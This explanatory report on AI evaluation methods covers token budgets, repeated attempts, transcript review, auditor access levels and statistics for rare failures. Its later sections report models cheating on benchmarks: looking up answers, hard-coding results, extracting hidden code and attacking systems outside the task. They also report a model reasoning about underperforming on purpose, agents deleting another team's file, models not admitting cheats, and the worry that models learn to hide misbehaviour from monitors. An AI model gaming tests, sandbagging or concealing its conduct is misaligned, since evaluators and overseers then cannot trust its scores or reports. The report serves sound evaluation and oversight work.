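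Tight time limits can also make a fast scaffold look like a more capable one. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic scaffold. Extending the limits up to 32-fold closed the gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. At the standard limits, more than half of all failed attempts had run out of time.

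### Testing with much larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from AISI, is the most detailed study of this bias. The researchers ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, with budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens. The study covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though no benchmark has results for all of them.

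Each model made five attempts per task under each set of conditions. When an attempt's record grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. This technique, called *context compaction*, lets an attempt continue even when its full record is too long for the model to read at once.

On the five main benchmarks, models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, they learned after each submission whether it was correct (or, on the medical benchmark HealthBench, how many points it earned). In the other, they learned only that the answer had been saved. An attempt succeeded if any of its answers was correct. To save tokens, the researchers ended an attempt when the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

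### Which benchmarks lose the most

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their own budgets with scores at the budgets other evaluators typically publish. Where published budgets varied, they used the top of the range. The last column here divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Tested budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
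| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 12 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on HealthBench barely drop when the compute budget is small. SWE-Bench Pro scores drop only a little at 16 million tokens, but some evaluators stop the model after about 470,000. Scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam drop a lot, though the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks, so the average gain from a larger budget amounts to 1.4 tasks.

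The small gain on Terminal-Bench is misleading because tokens increased only from 7.3 million to 10 million. The 7.3 million also corresponds to the longest time limit on any of its tasks, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. Most ordinary runs therefore stop far earlier, which fits the many timeouts Buchanan and colleagues found. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that increasing tokens from 1 million to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

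McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a curve had flattened by measuring its slope over the last doubling of the budget. They called it flat if the score was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, or about 0.3 points for that doubling.

- On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.
- On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system to find a hidden string, all ten models were still improving at 50 million.
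- On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at the largest budgets.
- On HealthBench, all six models had flattened within 16,000 tokens.

Results on the other three benchmarks were mixed. The test is also strict, because a curve on Terminal-Bench counts as still rising if as few as two of the 430 attempts succeed in the second half of the budget.

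A task's subject alone doesn't determine how much a small budget lowers a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, found that much larger budgets brought one model only a negligible improvement on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A weak model can use up a larger budget without solving more tasks. This is probably why the oldest model tested on The Last Ones in the AISI study stopped improving early as its budget grew.

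### Why newer models can lose more

Tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

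Cutting off long tasks lowers the score of a new model that could finish them, but not of an old model that couldn't. McFadyen and colleagues analysed six benchmarks and found that newer models solved more tasks on all six, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solved task on four. Newer models also gained more from each increase in budget on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but the other three benchmarks showed little or no such trend.

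The token budget affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures a model's *time horizon*, here the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models in its cybersecurity tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

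The shortfall won't necessarily keep growing. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a similar rise over time in the largest budget that models can use, but no consistent trend in how much they gain per token. Newer models can also be so capable that a small budget is enough. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest of its narrow cybersecurity tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget can't raise those scores much, so the evaluator needs harder tasks.

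### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can spend the same number of tokens on one long attempt or on ten attempts a tenth as long, counting the task as solved if any of them succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues calculated both from their records:

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten overtake one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
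| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

At the full budget, ten short attempts did better on average than one long attempt on all five benchmarks. On the three benchmarks where models use tools, the short attempts did better only when each had at least several hundred thousand tokens. The advantage was smaller for newer models, and on FrontierMath three of the four newest did better with one long attempt.

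The HealthBench gain is probably overstated. An AI judge scored the answers with considerable random error, and the researchers counted any score above 0.38 as a success. Taking the best of ten attempts favours the ones that the judge scored too high. The researchers argue that the errors cancel out because the judge was as likely to score too high as too low, but that works for an average, not for the best of ten. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, because a check of the judge found only one wrong answer marked correct out of 2,186.

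Several short attempts can't replace one long attempt when a task takes a minimum number of tokens to complete. Splitting 100 million tokens into ten attempts at The Last Ones would give each attempt 10 million, but no model completed the task with fewer than 30 million.

### What a low-budget score supports

It is safest to read a low-budget score as a lower bound. If a model solves 30% of tasks with 1 million tokens, it can solve at least 30% with more, allowing for random error. This holds when any correct answer during an attempt counts. If only the last answer counts, a longer attempt can lower the score. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored the attempts made without feedback, counting only the first or only the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

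Low-budget scores can also be used to compare models at that budget, which is useful to someone choosing a model for quick, cheap work. The evaluator should tell the models about the limit in advance. METR notes that an agent expecting to work for a day may follow a different strategy from one expecting to work for a week. An attempt cut off at 1 million tokens may therefore score lower than one planned for 1 million, though METR doesn't know how large this effect is in practice.

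If the curve has clearly flattened, its level can be used to estimate the model's ceiling, but only after the evaluator has checked why attempts ended. In the AISI study, most attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating its answer, not because it ran out of tokens. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by METR researchers, cites PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to train a small model. Several models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. In such cases, a flat curve may reflect a scaffold that doesn't keep the agent working.

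Buchanan and colleagues had better evidence of a ceiling. With time limits extended 32 times, most of their agents rarely timed out, yet the curves still levelled off below 100%. More time wouldn't have helped those scaffolds much with the remaining tasks, though a different scaffold might have.

### Estimating the rest of the curve

When a curve is still rising, an evaluator might extend it to estimate success at larger budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that rate held, the model would score about 35% with 100 million. But success can't exceed 100%, so the curve must eventually flatten, and the evaluator doesn't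 know where.

The curve of score against computation can also bend upwards. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on long computer tasks rose only from 2.0% to 2.5% when attempts went from 50 steps to 100. If it rose by the same amount with each further doubling, it would reach about 4% at 1,300 steps. The measured rate was 11.5%, probably because most of the tasks take more than 100 steps to complete.

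A more careful method extrapolates each task separately. If a model has a chance *q* of solving a task in one block of computation, and every further block gives it the same chance, its chance of success within *K* blocks is

> 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*

If *q* is 10%, the formula predicts a 57% chance of success over eight blocks. It ignores any progress the model carries over from one block to the next, and it predicts zero for any task the model never solves in a single block. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and short attempts would not have predicted those successes.

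*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) tested the formula on 57 olympiad-level maths problems, with blocks of 200,000 tokens. The formula predicted GPT-5.5's success over eight blocks with a typical error of 1.4 percentage points, but the error for Claude Opus 4.8 was 4.2 points. Opus often needed several blocks to write out a proof, even when given a sketch of the solution. Once the researchers measured this and added it to the formula, the error for Opus fell to 1.7 points.

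That correction doesn't save computation, because the attempts with a sketch also ran for up to eight blocks. When Hasan and colleagues learned the correction from some problems and applied it to others using only short attempts, it gave less than half of the improvement. AISI still lists forecasting high-budget results from low-budget runs as an open question.

Alternatively, the evaluator can continue a random sample of the failed attempts. Suppose a model solves 80 of 200 tasks within 5 million tokens. The evaluator picks 10 of the 120 failures at random, lets them run to 50 million, and sees 3 succeed. If 30% of all the failures would succeed with the larger limit, the full score is (80 + 36)/200, or 58%. This uses less than a quarter of the tokens that continuing every failure could take. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 8 points, but it avoids the bias from stopping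 every attempt at 5 million tokens.

### Whether large budgets are realistic

In AISI's March 2026 cybersecurity tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Cost is therefore a weak reason to think that results at this limit overstate what an ordinary user or a poorly funded attacker could achieve. Evaluations at this scale are expensive because they need many tasks and repeats, but an attacker may need only one success.

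The relevant figure for an attacker is the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the tests, proposed this measure. If $1 attempts succeed 2% of the time, a success costs $50. If $10 attempts succeed 30% of the time, it costs about $33, and if $60 attempts succeed 40% of the time, it costs $150. In both Irregular's and AISI's results, the cost per success fell and then rose as budgets grew, so it was lowest at an intermediate budget.

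The objection is stronger when the test gives the model help that a user wouldn't have. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 points when models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 when they didn't. Someone asking a hard factual question usually can't provide that feedback, but an attacker often can, because it is usually obvious whether a break-in has worked.

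McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve, since its low end shows what people with few resources could do, and its high end shows what a well-funded group could. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, likewise proposes that developers' safety frameworks account for realistic use of large budgets. A low-budget test can show that a capability is already cheap to use. If the model fails the test, a user with a larger budget may still succeed, and that larger budget may become affordable to many more people as token prices fall.

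## Testing without transcripts, expert grading or access to internals

An evaluator who runs every attempt at full length but keeps only the final scores learns less than the full suite would show. Reading transcripts and hiring experts take time, and developers don't always give access to a model's internals. The resulting error is mostly bias, because a grader that accepts a cheat or rejects a good answer will usually do the same on the next run.

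### Token probabilities and sampling controls

Token probabilities are an exception, since losing them adds random error. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator who sees only the answer sees the result of one draw. With the *log-probabilities* (the logarithms of those probabilities), the evaluator can calculate the model's chance of answering correctly, which is the same figure they would get by asking the question an unlimited number of times.

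In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking 100 questions once each gives a standard error of 5 points. Using log-probabilities lowers it to 2.9 points, the same as asking 300 questions once each. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a developer who can't give testers more time could partly make up for it by giving them log-probabilities.

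Log-probabilities reduce sampling the most when the model answers immediately. If it reasons for a thousand tokens first, the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning it happened to produce, and the evaluator has to sample again. Log-probabilities are therefore little help with agent tasks.

Sampling controls, such as the temperature setting, let an evaluator reproduce a developer's published result or check whether a difference comes from the settings. Without control over how a provider serves the model, the evaluator may not be testing the same model each time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some providers replaced a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without notice, and that services reselling access could run the same model at different numerical precision. In El Kady and colleagues' tests, lower precision alone shifted the results in some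 categories.

### Why an agent failed

An evaluator can't tell from a score of zero whether the model was unable to do the task, refused to do it or had a broken tool, but can often find out from the transcript. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used an AI model to check 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks against written criteria. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacle didn't always cause the failure, since an agent can recover from a crash and then fail for another reason.

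Some failures came from contradictory instructions. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Agents sometimes explained why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as the answer.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much such problems can distort a score. They took the airline section of τ-bench, in which an agent has to follow company policy while talking to a simulated customer, and looked for tasks that almost no agent solved or that better agents failed more often. AI judges then read the transcripts, and the researchers checked each question by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had an official answer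 that contradicted the policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

Their measure was the share of tasks an agent would solve on all of five attempts. Across 13 agents, it averaged 20.8% on the full set of 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 left after the faulty ones were removed. That is about 10.4 tasks and 10 tasks respectively, so the score rose because the agents almost never solved a faulty task on all five attempts. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' capability by half, but nobody knows how the agents would have done on repaired versions of the faulty tasks.

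A reduced suite would reproduce the error, since 25 tasks chosen at random would include 12 or 13 faulty ones on average and give a score of about 21%.

Refusals matter most in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a model that can't design a weapon and one that refuses to both score zero. The model that refuses is less safe, because someone may find a way around the refusal. Some models also stop working on a task without saying why. Charnock and colleagues point out that visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can help to distinguish these cases. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model would have looked bad at physics from its score alone, but it had reasoned that it should answer questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty.

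### When cheating counts as success

Agents also pass tasks they haven't solved. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports eight cases on AssistantBench where an agent found the official answer online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the checks. Log analysis also revealed that a scaffold distributed with τ-bench included real test tasks among its worked examples. The researchers discovered this only after they had paid for the runs.

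If all models cheated equally often, their scores would be too high but their order might survive. Suppose instead that on 100 tasks model A solves 50 honestly and cheats successfully on 5, while model B solves 45 and cheats successfully on 15:

| Treatment of successful cheats | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as successes | 55% | 60% |
| Count as failures | 50% | 45% |
| Leave out | 52.6% | 52.9% |

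An evaluator without transcripts can calculate only the first row, which puts the wrong model clearly ahead if the aim is to measure honest work. The other rows may also be wrong. Counting cheated tasks as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved them honestly. Leaving them out assumes that they were about as hard as the rest, but a model may cheat more on tasks that are too hard for it.

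This happened on a real leaderboard in June 2026. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which uses a success rate of 50% instead of AISI's 80%. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same basic scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. These are the estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
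| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The interval is enormous because leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks. The first estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last would almost certainly put it ahead of both. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It instead used OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

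In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked in its cybersecurity tests, including models from more than one developer, sometimes tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. The Chinese news article *最新安全评估报告* by 茄子 (2026) gives the rates, which ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If all of GPT-5.4's attempts to cheat had worked and nobody had read the transcripts, its score could have been up to 14 percentage points too high. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them.

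Cheating rates differ far more in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for a third Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the rates differ this much, an evaluator can't correct for cheating by subtracting the same few points from every model's score.

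The evaluator also can't subtract Gray Swan's rates from scores on another benchmark, because the rates are averages over 25 of the company's own private safety scenarios. The rates also include behaviour that wouldn't raise an ordinary benchmark score. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

### Finding cheats without reading everything

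Asking the model whether it cheated would take less work, but AISI found that models didn't consistently admit cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Visible reasoning wasn't enough either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning has become a less complete record of how models solve problems. An evaluator therefore also needs a record of the model's actions.

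AISI used an AI monitor to read both. It repeatedly adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheats that people had already found, but still treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST gives the same warning about its review of old agent transcripts. Its staff confirmed by hand every cheat the tool reported, but couldn't confirm that the tool had found them all.

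*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this uncertainty by planting shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted shortcuts, but an agent that finds a different one can still go unnoticed.

An evaluator can also read a random sample of transcripts. If a quarter of a model's successes are cheats, 20 random successes have a 99.7% chance of including at least one. If only 5% are cheats, the chance is 64%. The evaluator should sample successes when checking for an inflated score, because a failed cheat doesn't raise the score, and failures when checking for refusals or broken tools.

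Critics object that an evaluator with a fixed budget might do better to run more tasks than to have an expensive model read million-token transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading is cheaper than running, because a judge needs to read a transcript only a few times, while an agent's model processes its growing record at every step. They also argue that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs. That depends on what the evaluator already knows. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a 70% pass rate includes cheating won't find out by running more tasks. If earlier checks of the same tasks and similar models found no problems, more tasks may well be the better use of the budget.

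Transcripts can also show whether a success is safe to rely on. On 13 of the airline tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo yielded to this pressure about four times as often, though 13 tasks is a small sample.

### Work that passes the tests but isn't usable

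Automatic checks can also accept honest work that an expert would reject. The best evidence comes from software, where maintainers may reject code that passes their project's tests. In a 2025 comparison by METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to use as written. The usual faults were missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality.

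In a larger comparison from 2026, METR asked maintainers to review solutions to SWE-bench tasks. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, which Kirgis and colleagues cite as an example of quality that scores don't measure. METR allowed for maintainers being inconsistent and sometimes rejecting good human work too. The agents could not respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human programmer would, so the result describes their first submissions rather than the limit of what they could do.

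If half of every model's passes are unusable, a model that scores 60% produces usable work on 30% of tasks, which is below a 50% threshold. The ranking changes only if the unusable share differs between models, for instance because some write code that passes the tests but is hard to maintain.

Experts can grade a random sample instead of everything. Suppose a model passes 600 of 1,000 automatically graded tasks, and maintainers review 50 of those passes, chosen at random, and accept 25. The estimate is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30% usable work, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Without expert review, the estimate would be 60% with a margin of only 3 points, but it would be about 30 points too high. The experts should also check a few failures, because an automatic grader can reject good work.

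Some tasks have no automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. An evaluator without experts would have to drop such a task. The remaining suite would lean towards coding and maths, where success is easy to check and developers have therefore made the most progress. An AI judge may not be a good substitute for experts, since models did worse than people at another METR task, which was to score philosophical arguments.

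### What prompting doesn't find

Researchers distinguish three kinds of access to a model. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the visible reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, and often allows *fine-tuning*, training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. *White-box* access includes all of the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, and its *gradients*, which show how small changes inside the model would change its output.

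Fine-tuning can bring out a capability that the model does not normally show. If training on a few hundred examples of the right kind of answer raises a score from 10% to 60%, the model probably had most of the capability already. An evaluator with access to activations can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects patterns linked to, say, deliberate underperformance. Information about the training data can help the evaluator choose what to test. An evaluator who knows that a developer removed virology papers from the data can test whether the removal worked. Without these tools, the evaluator has to find the right prompt, and there are far too many possible prompts to try them all.

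*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025, describes an auditing game that is the best-known test of what such access adds. The researchers trained a model with the hidden aim of giving answers that the scoring system used in training would rate too highly, even when users wouldn't want them. Four teams who didn't know this then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, didn't find it.

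This result fits the case for deeper access but is weak evidence for it. Even if access made no difference, a single failure among four teams would have a one in four chance of falling on the team with the least access. The teams may also have differed in skill. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. Their methods included searching the training data and examining activations, but also prompting the model in unusual ways, which doesn't always require access to internals.

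### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When they think it may suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | prompts and outputs, visible reasoning, versions without refusal training, safety filters switched off | outline of training topics, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), details of safeguards | a minor update or a low-risk model |
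| AL2 | the above plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | the above plus sampling settings and how the developer ran its own evaluations | a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | the above plus activations, gradients and full access to safety filters | the above plus the contents of the training data and full internal test reports | a very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |

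Charnock and colleagues would also accept AL3 when software can give outsiders this access without exposing the developer's secrets. They match the levels to the wording of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The first two levels allow at least 20 business days of testing, and AL3 allows more.

AL1 is black-box access, but it gives a tester much more than an ordinary customer has. A customer's prompts go through safety filters to a model trained to refuse, so a failure may reflect only the safeguards. AL1 also gives testers more than some official testers have had. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They expect testers with three weeks or less to find mainly obvious problems, because there is little time to build a scaffold or repeat a failed run.

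One kind of access can't replace another. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave may be very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who has all the training data. Extra information is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read it. Charnock and colleagues based their levels on published practice, earlier research and conversations with experts, not on a measurement of how many dangerous capabilities testers miss at each level. The levels are a reasonable guide to what access to request, but an evaluator can't use them to put an error margin on a result.

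### Whether black-box testing is enough

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators who can only prompt a model will miss failures that white-box attacks, which use the model's internals, would find. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, accept this and add that black-box methods have been unreliable at detecting hidden triggers. Much of the evidence comes from openly available models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model from a leading company, so the size of the benefit for those models was unknown.

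A practical argument for black-box testing as a minimum is that it carries little risk of leaking a developer's secrets, whereas even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. It can also produce serious findings. METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its visible reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails, and that was enough to discover the cheating that had made the time horizon unusable.

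The argument for deeper access is strongest when a test finds nothing. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because more serious problems would then probably have surfaced too. It said it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to hide them. METR believes that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems and can't be done in a traditional pre-release test.

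Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should have access in proportion to the confidence their conclusions are meant to give. By that rule, black-box access is enough to support the claim "this model can break into the test network" and often "model A writes better code than model B", provided someone has read the transcripts. It is not enough to support the claim "this model has no hidden aims".

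Even an evaluator with deep access may be unable to share the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence that were missing, so readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure what it showed overall.

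## What a small test can rule out about rare failures

Evaluators of dangerous behaviour often hope to show that a failure is rare. Finding no failures in a test puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but if the test is short, that limit can be far too high to be useful. A reduced suite that estimates the average score well may still be much too small to reveal a rare failure.

### How much a clean run shows

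Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all go well is

> (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, the chance of 300 clean attempts is 4.9%, and for any higher *p* it is lower still. An evaluator who sees 300 clean attempts can therefore rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit is the *p* that gives a clean run exactly a 5% chance, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For more than about 30 attempts this is very close to 3/*n*, so statisticians call it the *rule of three*. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 0.05, −2.996, with the sign reversed.)

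| Clean attempts | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses | Chance that the test catches a 1-in-1,000 failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | nearly 100% |

Cutting a test from 1,000 attempts to 100 makes the margin of error on an average score about three times as wide, but it raises this limit on the failure rate tenfold. One failure in *n* attempts raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so an evaluator who wanted to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 would then need about 47,000 attempts in total instead of 30,000. At $10 an attempt, the average for AISI's long cybersecurity runs, even 30,000 attempts would cost $300,000.

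Widely used models need much lower limits than these. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. Ruling out that rate takes 3 million attempts without a failure.

### When the attempts don't fit the formula

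The rule of three assumes independent attempts, drawn from the conditions in which people will use the model. Test suites usually break both assumptions.

An evaluator might get 300 attempts by running ten prompts 30 times each. If some prompts trigger the failure and others never do, the test has only ten independent samples, and the upper limit on the share of prompts that trigger it is 26% instead of 1%. Prompts written from one template cause a milder version of the same problem.

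Rewording a prompt can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without designing the rewordings to trick the models being tested. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about 5 times in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 times in 1,000 with the worst rewording. The first figure is surely rough, but when they sampled answers directly, harmful ones did appear sooner for the rewordings they had rated riskiest. Finding no harmful answers with one wording is therefore weak evidence that other wordings are safe, and an attacker will keep using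 whichever wording works.

Grading errors also raise the limit. If the grader detects only 60% of failures, 300 attempts without a recorded failure give a limit of 1.7%. If the developer trained the model on the same prompts after an earlier test, a second run without failures may only show that the model has learned those prompts.

### Failures tied to particular items

Compare two models that each fail 0.5% of the time on a suite of 1,000 items. The first has a 1-in-200 chance of failing on every attempt at any item. The second always fails on the same five items and never on the others. These are the chances that a test finds no failure at all:

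| Test | Random failures | Five fixed items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 random items, once each | 61% | 59% |
| The same 100 items, ten times each | 0.7% | 59% |
| All 1,000 items, once each | 0.7% | 0% |

The 59% is roughly 0.9⁵, since each of the five items has a 90% chance of being left out. When the short test misses all five, the second model scores 100% on it and 99.5% on the full suite, so the estimation gap is only half a point. To reduce the chance of a miss to 5%, the evaluator would have to run about 450 of the 1,000 items, or 950 if only one item triggered the failure.

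An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect should spread the attempts over as many items as possible. Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more randomly chosen items never lowers the chance of catching at least one failure.

Real failures are often a mixture, with a small chance on many prompts and a larger one on a few. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). They first took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request:

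| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one, 10,000 answers each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

One safe answer doesn't show that a prompt is safe. But the results in the last column depend heavily on the AI judge that marked the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false flag. Evaluators who sample this much need to read the flagged answers before counting them.

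### How software testers measure the loss

Software engineers have the same problem when they shorten a program's test suite. They have studied it for decades, and they judge a shortened suite by the faults it still catches. *Temporal Modeling of Change History for Black-Box Test Suite Minimization* (2026) uses two measures. The first is the share of fault-revealing tests that remain in the shortened suite. The second, the *fault detection rate*, is the share of faulty program versions for which at least one such test remains.

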